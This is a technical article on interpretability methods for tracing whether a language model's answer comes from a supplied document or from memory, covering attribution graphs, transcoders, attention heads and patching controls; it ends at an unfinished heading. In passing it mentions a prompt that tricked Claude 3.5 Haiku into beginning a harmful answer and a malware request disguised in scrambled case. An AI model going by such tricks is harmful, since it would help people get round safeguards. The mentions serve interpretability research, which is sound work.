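Here is an invented example with far fewer nodes than a real graph. The note pairs Michael Jordan with tennis, and the model answers "tennis". After rescaling, the answer takes 0.6 of its input from a "tennis in the note" feature, 0.3 from a "Jordan's sport" feature and 0.1 from an error node. The tennis feature takes 0.8 from the word "tennis" in the note and 0.2 from error. The Jordan feature takes 0.9 from the name and 0.1 from error. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the row of B for the answer:

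| Where the paths start | Calculation | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| The note's token | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The name's token | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Error nodes | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.25 |

The graph has no node for the model's memory, so the path of a recalled fact starts at the token that triggered the recall, in this case the name.

The 0.25 from error nodes has no known source. The note's share could be anywhere from 0.48, if none of that came from the note, to 0.73, if all of it did. The name's share could likewise be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.52. The note probably contributes more to the answer than the name here, but the graph doesn't quite rule out the reverse.

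These figures are shares of influence within the graph, not measures of how far the answer depends on the note. A share of 0.48 doesn't mean that deleting the note would lower the answer's probability by 48%. Without the note, the model would attend to other positions and other features would become active, including any that retrieve the sport from memory. A graph drawn with the note in place doesn't show these changes.

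The shares also don't distinguish contributions that raised the answer's score from those that lowered it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Michael Jordan's sport in a prompt without a note, features related to basketball raised the score for "basketball" and lowered the score for "football". In the invented example, the Jordan feature may well lower the score for "tennis", and its 0.3 would then measure how strongly memory counted against the answer. The researchers mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. If the Jordan feature's edge to the answer were the only negative one, this would raise the note's share from 0.48 to 0.69 and the error share from 0.25 to 0.31, with no change in the model. Anyone who reports such a share should therefore say how they treated negative weights.

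### Pruning and labelling

A full graph is too large to read. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the answer and keep the top ones, which together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of its target, and keep the edges that make up about 98% of what is left. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report these results:

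| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error nodes. Nodes removed by pruning also count as errors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated the method across five organisations in August 2025, do this by adding each removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and position.

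When the question is which source an answer relies on, pruning can remove the competing explanation. Suppose it removed the Jordan feature from the invented example. The note's share would stay at 0.48 and the error share would rise to 0.52, so the note's true share could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1. The drawing would show only a single path, from the note to the answer. The shares should therefore be calculated from the full graph, and the pruned graph used only to decide what to look at.

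The nodes also need labels, which mostly come from people. To label a feature, an investigator looks at the texts that activate it most strongly, the tokens whose scores it raises, and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to one word and features in late layers often promote one word, so both are easier to label than features in the middle layers. Investigators then group nodes with similar roles. In a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three as one unit. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

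Features are easy to mislabel even in a simple subject like addition. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They found the mistake because they could check every possible pair of two-digit numbers. No such complete check exists for a feature labelled "Jordan's sport".

### How complete the graphs are

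Two scores, both defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), describe how much of a graph leads back to something known. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the answer. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the answer through features alone.

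In the invented example, the replacement score is 0.48 + 0.27 = 0.75. The completeness score averages the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error, which is 0.9 for the answer, 0.8 for the tennis feature and 0.9 for the Jordan feature. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is about 0.87. Completeness is higher because it counts an error near the start of a path only against the node that the error feeds, whereas the replacement score excludes everything that flows from the error.

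For attributing an answer to its sources, the replacement score is the one that matters, because whatever it leaves out has no known origin. Ameisen and colleagues publish a pair of sample graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". Both transcoders had 10 million features:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
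| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures are for one prompt, but the averages over a larger set also favoured the cross-layer version. With a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. If a graph for the tennis prompt had the same score, the investigator could know the note's share only to within a range 0.39 wide, or 0.63 wide with the per-layer graph. Ranges that wide would be too imprecise to settle many real disputes about whether the note or memory contributed more.

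The largest transcoders had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku, so the fit was worse on the model that people used. The error also varies between prompts. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware disguised in scrambled upper and lower case, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request it refused. Unusual text, including rare names, could cause the same difficulty. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that many of their graphs contained too much error to trace the important steps.

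Training the replacement model to match the original's output more closely doesn't necessarily raise its replacement score. In one GPT-2 experiment, extra training brought the two models' predictions closer together, but the score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports better scores on GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. Both models are much smaller than those an auditor would normally need to check, and a replacement score of 0.8 still leaves a fifth of the influence without a source.

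### Transcoders or neurons

In late 2026, researchers can build a graph from cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons. Cross-layer transcoders produce graphs with shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from a token to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a per-layer one. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, because successive layers amplified the same information. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break the path between a note and the answer.

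Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues confirmed on GPT-2 that cross-layer transcoders generally do better than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though they found the per-layer ones "not dramatically worse". Per-layer transcoders take fewer resources to train, partly because they can be trained one layer at a time. A cross-layer feature needs a separate set of output weights for every later layer, so the memory for these weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and all the layers have to be trained together.

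The more serious objection to the cross-layer design is that it can show one step where the model takes several. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this in a toy model whose computation the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results, and the usual penalties on feature activity encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk themselves. In their per-layer graph for Copenhagen, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph showed none of this. A direct edge from a name to an answer might therefore represent a real shortcut in the model or several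 steps of recall that the transcoder has merged.

Neurons avoid this problem because they are already part of the model. They need no further training and introduce no reconstruction error, so a graph of neurons has no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons and found neurons clearly worse. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison used only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. The comparison did not test the same tracing method on plain neurons.

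Arora and colleagues traced how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method kept 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. The steps are less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder because the two graphs were so similar, even though one used neurons and the other used transcoder features from a different model.

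However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand from automatically generated descriptions, already knowing which groups to expect. One of the two neurons in their "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The researchers say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire address the remaining doubt about whether single neurons mean anything. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, so few of the activations matter much at any one time. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others. A second model, given written descriptions of the neurons, could tell with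 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though this was in comparison with random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on related subjects. When the second model used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off.

The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In one of their examples, a neuron for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. If a neuron like this lay on the path to an answer, its label could mislead an investigator about which fact the model used.

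Transcoder features are easier to label than neurons, but a transcoder graph leaves part of the influence on the answer unexplained, at error nodes, while a neuron graph accounts for all of it. Neurons now seem a reasonable starting point for models that have no good transcoder. Where both are available, drawing both graphs is worth the extra work, since a path that appears in only one of them may come from the method rather than from the model.

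### Open tools

Anthropic has not released its transcoders for Haiku, so outside researchers work on open models. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer to draw graphs, prune them and run interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The software's page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, now lists transcoders for more models, some of them larger. Cross-layer transcoders are available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Per-layer transcoders are available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion.

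Researchers whose model isn't on the list can train their own transcoder with a library such as CLT-Forge. Draye and colleagues used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage needed for the recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Arora and colleagues have also released their code for tracing neurons.

Investigators can draw graphs in the browser on the website Neuronpedia, without programming. For Qwen3-1.7B, the site also offers an extended graph from the research group OpenMOSS. This graph has separate nodes for attention, so an investigator can see which features led the model to attend to a particular position.

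## Telling reading from recall in the graph

When a note pairs Michael Jordan with tennis, the note and the model's memory lead to different words, so an investigator can tell the paths in the graph apart by the word each one promotes. If the note pairs him with basketball instead, every path promotes the same word, so the investigator has to look at where each path starts and which features it passes through.

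### What each route looks like

Ameisen and colleagues traced a case of recall alone, using the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path ran from the name, through features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities, to features for discussions of basketball. Another ran from the words "plays" and "sport" and promoted the names of sports in general, including football. Only the path from the name carried a fact about Jordan. When the researchers suppressed the features at the start of either path, the answer's score changed a lot, but the features on the other path changed much less.

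Reading usually gives a shorter path than recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, features for the word "Sally", at that word's position, have edges to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the answer itself, with no features for facts about Sally in between. If the model reads its answer from the basketball note, the path should start at the word "basketball" in the note and lead to features that promote saying "basketball".

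The end of the path does little to distinguish reading from recall, because both routes finish at features that promote the answer. Two graphs can also end in different features when the answer has the same source. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. The start of a path can be unclear too. Lindsey and colleagues often saw one feature active on several neighbouring tokens, and in some prompts the model stored important information on punctuation. If the model copied "basketball" from the prompt, the answer might therefore appear to come from the full stop after that word.

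### Recall triggered by the document

With the basketball note in the prompt, at least three paths can lead to the answer:

| Where the path starts | Features along the way | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "basketball" in the note | the word "basketball" | supplied text |
| "Michael Jordan" in the question | Jordan, then basketball | memory |
| "Michael Jordan" in the note | Jordan, then basketball | memory |

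The path from the name in the note is easy to misread because it starts inside the document. Anyone who adds up influence by document will credit it to the note. But the model could follow the same path if the note mentioned Jordan without naming his sport, since the recall process that Geva and colleagues described can also start at a name in a document.

The wording of this note makes the problem worse. Up to its last word, the note is almost identical to the prompt that Ameisen and colleagues used to study recall. Because a language model predicts the next token at every position, features for basketball may well be active at the word "of", before the model has reached "basketball", and attention can carry them from there to the end of the question.

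If 60% of the influence on an answer starts at tokens in the note, with 25 points from "basketball" and 35 from Jordan's name, most of the note's apparent contribution is probably recall. An investigator should therefore report the influence of the answer's token separately from that of the rest of the note, and check which features each path passes through. Reordering the note also helps. In "Basketball is the sport that Michael Jordan plays", the model processes the answer before the name, so the features at "basketball" can't contain anything that this mention of the name triggered.

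The opposite mistake is also possible. The name in the note may help the model find the right sentence, which is part of reading. It does this mostly by affecting where attention heads attend, which the graph does not record.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Researchers have also compared reading and recall by studying whole attention heads and MLP layers. These components are coarser than features, but the studies cover many prompts, whereas a graph covers one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), an early example, scored each head by its importance for predicting the remembered answer and for predicting the answer in the prompt. It called the top 5% on the first score memory heads and the top 5% on the second context heads.

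Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, sorted the heads of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used a method that starts from the answer's score and works backwards through the model, giving each head h a share of the credit, R(h). They then calculated

D(h) = average R(h) with a false document − average R(h) with no document

In the runs with a document, the model gave the document's false answer, which must have come from the document. In the runs without one, it gave the correct answer, which must have come from memory. The 100 heads with the highest D were labelled in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest, parametric heads. Each group made up roughly 10% to 15% of a model's heads.

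The researchers tested the labels by removing heads from Llama 3.1. Removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered the score for correct answers by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The labels also carried over to a second set of questions. When the model had a document, it did about as well without its parametric heads, and slightly better if the document was false. But removing in-context heads also hurt answers without a document. Some of these heads evidently process the question, which a model has to do whichever source it uses.

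Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore divided the in-context heads into task heads, which process the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer. To test the retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The models then produced the title in 87% to 97% of cases, compared with 4% to 16% with random heads. To test the parametric heads, they recorded the heads' outputs while a model processed a statement about one person, then inserted those outputs while it processed a question about another. Outputs from a statement about Albert Einstein could make the model answer that Mike Tyson was a physicist. The models attributed the first person's details to the second in 35% to 44% of cases, compared with 7% to 13% with random heads.

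The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the retrieval heads to detect whether an answer came from the document. Given one answer from the document and one from recall, it ranked the copied one higher at least 94% of the time, far better than the methods based on deleting text. But the training documents contained false answers, so the result doesn't show what the classifier would do with the basketball note, where the retrieval heads might copy a word that the model has also recalled.

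Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied questions whose answer is a phrase in the document. They looked for the components that models use to copy the answer from the context and those they use to recall it from memory. They wrote contexts for 1,000 factual questions. To make the models copy, they replaced the answer in the context with a similar one, such as New York for Seattle. To make the models answer from memory, they replaced it with something meaningless, such as a dash. They then took the activity of one component at a time from a run with a corrupted prompt, put it into the normal run, and scored the component as 1 minus the probability that the model still gave its answer.

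In the study's three main models, about 10 attention heads were enough for a score above 0.95 when the model copied. When it answered from memory, a high score took more than 30 heads, and the MLP layers mattered more. The most important components for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. These results fit the graphs, in which a copied word takes a short path and a remembered fact passes through several groups of features. But part of the difference may come from the experiment's design, because a dash where the answer should be is an unusual input. MLPs can also matter for copying. In Llama-3-8B, the last MLP layer alone scored 0.9.

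Basu and colleagues also found that heads used for copying keep attending to the document when the model answers from memory. One head attended so reliably to the answer's position that they used it to produce citations. It still attended strongly to the word substituted into the document when the model ignored that word and answered from memory. A map of attention weights would wrongly suggest that the model had used the document. An attribution graph is better because its edges also reflect what the head carried and whether that raised the answer's score. But when the document and the model's memory agree, such a head may raise the score of an answer the model would have recalled anyway.

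Copying also seems easy to switch on. When Basu and colleagues increased the attention to the replaced word, the models gave that word in 92% of the cases they had previously answered from memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared contexts that contained the same false answer in a relevant or an irrelevant sentence. They computed the average difference in three small models' internal activity between the two kinds of context, then added it to that activity or subtracted it. Making the models copy took a tenth of the strength needed to make them recall, and it worked at several positions, while making them recall worked only at the token of the false answer. Even so, the researchers at best induced copying in 15% to 46% of cases, compared with 25% to 74% for recall.

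The labels on heads are less stable than these results suggest. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues that a head can contribute to both reading from context and recall from memory at once. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), related research found that context heads and memory heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. So an investigator can't tell from a head's label whether a particular answer was read or recalled.

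### Copying a name

Even simple copying can draw on memory. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "The name printed on the badge is Tolkien" and asked for the name, using 100 famous names and five templates. The questions could be answered only from the prompt, so the model had to read it.

In one experiment, the researchers let the final position get information about the name only through a chosen range of the model's 36 layers. The model never answered correctly when the range was in the first half, but a range of 12 layers in the second half could restore nearly all the correct answers. The layers around the 20th and those at the end mattered most, while those around the 24th mattered less. However, the researchers used only one-token names and first excluded the cases in which their method already spoiled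 the answer, so the late layers may be enough only for the easier names.

Next, they stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name but let the final position attend to both. Almost half the time, the model gave another name for the same person, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien" or "George" for "Orwell". The prompt still determined who the answer was about, but the extra words must have come from memory. In two of the five templates, the model often gave a wrong name or no name. In those templates, the final position had also stopped attending strongly to the name, and restoring this attention fixed almost all the errors.

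The surrounding words therefore help partly by directing attention to the name. The model almost always failed when the final position could attend only to those words, so they generally don't store the name themselves. However, the model recovered more names when a true description was added, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". A false description, or a vague one such as "a human", did not help. This benefit probably also relied on what the model had learned in training, since it depended on the description being true.

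These results also show that the layer at which information reaches the final position is a poor guide to its source. He and colleagues found copying in the later layers, and Kahardipraja and colleagues found that retrieval heads contribute most there. But Geva and colleagues showed that recalled facts can also reach the final position in the later layers, and many of the graphs by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model collects information from earlier tokens in its early layers.

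### A medical answer that uses both

Many useful answers need both the prompt and what the model learned in training. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When they asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku answered "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

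The prompt never mentions preeclampsia. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the woman's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other signs. The facts about the patient came from the prompt, while the links from those facts to the diagnosis and from the diagnosis to vision problems came from training. Each step was clearly either read or recalled, but the distinction makes little sense for the answer as a whole.

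To test the path, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite. That is a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the other candidate diagnoses in the graph. The original answer therefore depended on the preeclampsia features.

It's less clear how much the answer depended on each fact about the patient. The pregnancy features were by far the strongest input to the diagnosis, followed by those for blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less. A doctor would want to know whether the model would have suggested preeclampsia for any pregnant woman with abdominal pain. Suppressing the diagnosis can't show this. Changing the blood pressure in the prompt to a normal value would be a better test.

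In another case, a 45-year-old man had a month of fatigue, mild breathlessness and ankles that swelled by evening. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active and received input from the features for breathlessness and swollen ankles. But the answer also drew on features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and these received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was distinguishing between the two conditions.

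One explanation is that the model associates chest pain with any heart complaint, so the details of this patient hardly mattered. Another is that the input missing from the graph passed through error nodes or affected attention. Haiku's written explanation lists the man's symptoms and gives sensible reasons for the question, but Haiku could have written that however it had chosen the answer, so it doesn't settle which is right.

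These are selected examples with textbook symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an auditor can't expect most answers to split so clearly into steps.

### Why the model copied that word

The graph's largest gap for telling reading from recall is that it treats attention patterns as frozen and doesn't explain them. In the Aunt Sally prompt, it shows that the model copied "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word instead of "visiting" or "sad". The model probably did so because "Sally" follows an earlier "Aunt", as induction heads do in much smaller models, but the graph doesn't confirm this.

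The gap matters more when the model chooses from memory. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku answered "B". Nothing in the prompt says which year is correct, so the choice must depend on memory. Yet the graph traces the answer mainly to the letter "B" in the prompt and leaves out the step in which the model picked 1945, so by the marks described above, the answer looks as if it was read from the prompt.

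The same thing could happen with a real document. A model might be asked for a patient's current dose of a drug when the chart lists three doses from different dates. If the model copies the one that matches the usual adult dose, the graph will show a path from that number in the chart to the answer, just as it would if the model had used the dates. The path is good evidence that the number came from the chart, but it doesn't show whether the model chose it by the dates or from memory. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases the gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

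### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. Before a head sets its attention weights, it computes a score for each earlier position k from the current position q:

score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ · W · x(k)

Here x is the residual stream at a position and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. Writing x at both positions as a sum of sparse autoencoder features turns the score into a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. The pair of feature i at q and feature j at k contributes

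f(i) · f(j) · (d(i)ᵀ · W · d(j))

where f is a feature's activation and d is its direction. If a feature for "about to give an answer" has an activation of 2, a feature for "correct answer" has an activation of 3 and the last factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Other terms involve the autoencoder's constant offset and its error, and together all the terms add up to the score exactly.

An investigator also needs to know which heads carried a given edge of the graph. For an edge from feature s to feature t, the contribution of head h is

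a(s) · a(t) · (v(t)ᵀ · O(h) · V(h) · v(s)) · attention(h)

The a's are the activations of the two features, the v's are their directions, and the matrices V(h) and O(h) determine what the head carries across. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But steps through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the explanation may hold only for the exact prompt.

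For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the attention calculation, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. This required suppressing the features in 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers held the rest of the attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads, so other heads seem to compensate when some stop attending.

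For the war question, the heads attended to option B because features for "correct answer" were active there. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer as expected. The researchers traced them back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the connection between those two. The attention method explained how the model chose option B once 1945 was marked as correct, but not how it recalled that 1945 was correct.

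Another test shows that memory can affect an answer without the model first recalling the fact. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, while others did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall "yellow" and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

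A model might check a note in the same way. Given the basketball note, it could copy the word because it detects that Jordan and basketball go together. The graph would then contain no path from Jordan through basketball features to the answer, even though memory had affected the choice. An investigator who searched only for such a path would wrongly conclude that memory had no effect.

It's also doubtful that "correct answer" features explain how models select answers in general. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model processes text from left to right, so it can't mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options. Some models in the Llama 3 family still do well when the options come first. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 91.8% on one set of science questions in this order, compared with 98.6% when the question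 came first. Nearly the same heads contributed most in both orders. This suggests that the model uses the same mechanism in both, although the same heads could select the answer in different ways. The objection applies to most prompts with documents, because the document usually comes before the question.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the head that selected the answer to the war question, using ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend to and copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. This makes it more useful for studying how models read documents, though the researchers say they checked only a handful of examples.

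Luger and colleagues also found a case in which the attended word was unrelated to the features that drew the head's attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An investigator who sees a head attend to a word in a document should therefore check which features are active at that position before deciding what the model took from it.

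Even a complete account of one score would not fully explain the attention pattern, because each position's weight also depends on the scores of the others. If there are only two positions, with scores of 3 and 1, the head gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the lower score rises to 3, both weights become 0.5, although the first score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the score for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the features that kept attention away from the alternatives. For a chart with three doses, those features would be half of the explanation. They also left out the effect of word order, which probably matters when a text mentions two aunts and the model should choose the one mentioned more recently.

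Other researchers are trying to make attention easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to find the features that affect attention scores without training an autoencoder. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes a model attend to far fewer positions. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of the influence took about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions and fewer than a third as many heads as in ordinary GPT-2. But the extra training changes the model, so this approach is of little use to an auditor who has to explain an answer that a model has already given.

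## Testing a traced path by changing the model's internal features

A graph may show a path from the word "basketball" in a note to the answer, but the original model may not use that path. To check, the investigator changes the features on the path while the original model runs and sees whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Choosing and changing the features

The investigator starts with a group of features that have related meanings, because a concept is often split across several features. Lindsey and colleagues label and group the features before measuring any effects, so they can't regroup them afterwards to fit the results.

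Multiplying a feature's activation by a factor α adds

(α − 1) · a · d

to the model's activity, where a is the original activation and d is the direction that the feature writes to. A factor of 0 removes the feature, a negative factor pushes the activity the opposite way, and a factor above 1 strengthens the feature. Patching instead copies in the values from a run on another prompt, which can also introduce features that were not active before.

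The position of the change also matters. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet, and it ended the second line with "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that line. They then suppressed these features and raised one for "green" at each position in turn, which affected the last word only when done at the line break. With the basketball note, an investigator should likewise test changes at the word "basketball" and at Jordan's name separately.

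Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so Lindsey and colleagues choose a layer and hold the changed values fixed up to it. The procedure guarantees that features before that layer respond exactly as the graph's direct edges predict. Only later features can respond differently from the graph's predictions. This may happen because the graph missed a stronger mechanism, or because a chain of several steps exists in the replacement model but not in the original. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure doesn't force to match the graph.

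Finally, the investigator can hold attention fixed or let it respond to the change, and this choice can reverse the result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked Haiku into starting a harmful answer. After one sentence, the model wrote "However" and refused to go on. The graph linked "However" to features that mark the start of a new sentence. When they set those features to zero with attention held fixed, the model mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond, the model continued the harmful answer. The features mattered mainly through their effect on attention, and the graph does not include that effect.

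Changing a feature while holding attention fixed tests the path in the graph. If attention is allowed to respond, the test shows the full effect of the change, including any effect on what the heads attend to. Both versions are useful because a model can use information from a note only if some heads attend to it.

### Controls

Almost any large disturbance can change a model's answer, so a changed answer alone does not show that the chosen features carried the relevant fact. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) reduced this problem by designing patches that each had one predicted result. They gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts in the form "The r of X is Y". The facts were about invented words, so the models could not have learned them in training. Each question required the model to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down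 every intermediate word.

For each step, the researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that the step led to a different word. They ran the model on the changed prompt and copied its internal activity at that word into the original run, at the place where the model had stated the original word. They knew where the changed chain would end, so they could count how often the final answer became that particular word. With Qwen3-4B, patching at layer 8 of 36, they got these results and compared them with four controls (the ranges cover several layers):

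| Patch | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the stated step | Whether the answer depends on the step | Predicted answer in 76.9% of cases |
| Same activity at a random position | Whether any disturbance has the same effect | Predicted answer in 8.9% to 12.5% |
| A word from another question | Whether the model just repeats the inserted word | Inserted word in 1% to 15% |
| At the fact in the prompt | How often patching works when the fact must matter | Predicted answer in 83% |
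| After the answer | Whether the procedure itself creates changes | No changes |

One successful patch on one prompt is weak evidence, because patches at random positions also gave the predicted answer about one time in nine. An auditor explaining a single answer should therefore repeat the test on several versions of the prompt, with different names and wordings.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the written step directly and let the model continue. The model then gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, 11.4 percentage points more often than with patching on the same items. They conclude that editing text overstates how much an answer depends on a written step. But part of the gap may arise because the patch replaces activity at only one layer, while an edit changes activity at every layer and remains in the text the model continues from. Patching the original fact also failed in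 17% of cases, although the model had no other source for that fact.

The most common control applies the same change to an equal number of unrelated features. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment by Goodfire in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 0.91.

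A group of neurons can affect an answer more than random neurons do without carrying any information about the question. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level whatever the country, so they supplied something all the answers depended on, not information specific to a country such as France or Sweden.

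In the sport example, features for "the user wants the name of a sport" could mislead an investigator in the same way. Suppressing them might well change "basketball" to something else, while suppressing random features would not. But these features would be active in a question about any athlete's sport. Copying in their values from a prompt about a tennis player would expose the mistake, because the answer would stay "basketball".

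Even a patch with a predicted result needs a donor control, which copies in activity from an unrelated question. In a second experiment, Yavuz patched 12 neurons per question in three small models, using two-step questions like the riddle. Copying in values from a question about the first step alone made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. But values from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead, so much of the effect was disruption. The patch did raise the score of "Simba" in particular, which is evidence that it carried content.

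### Applying the test to the basketball note

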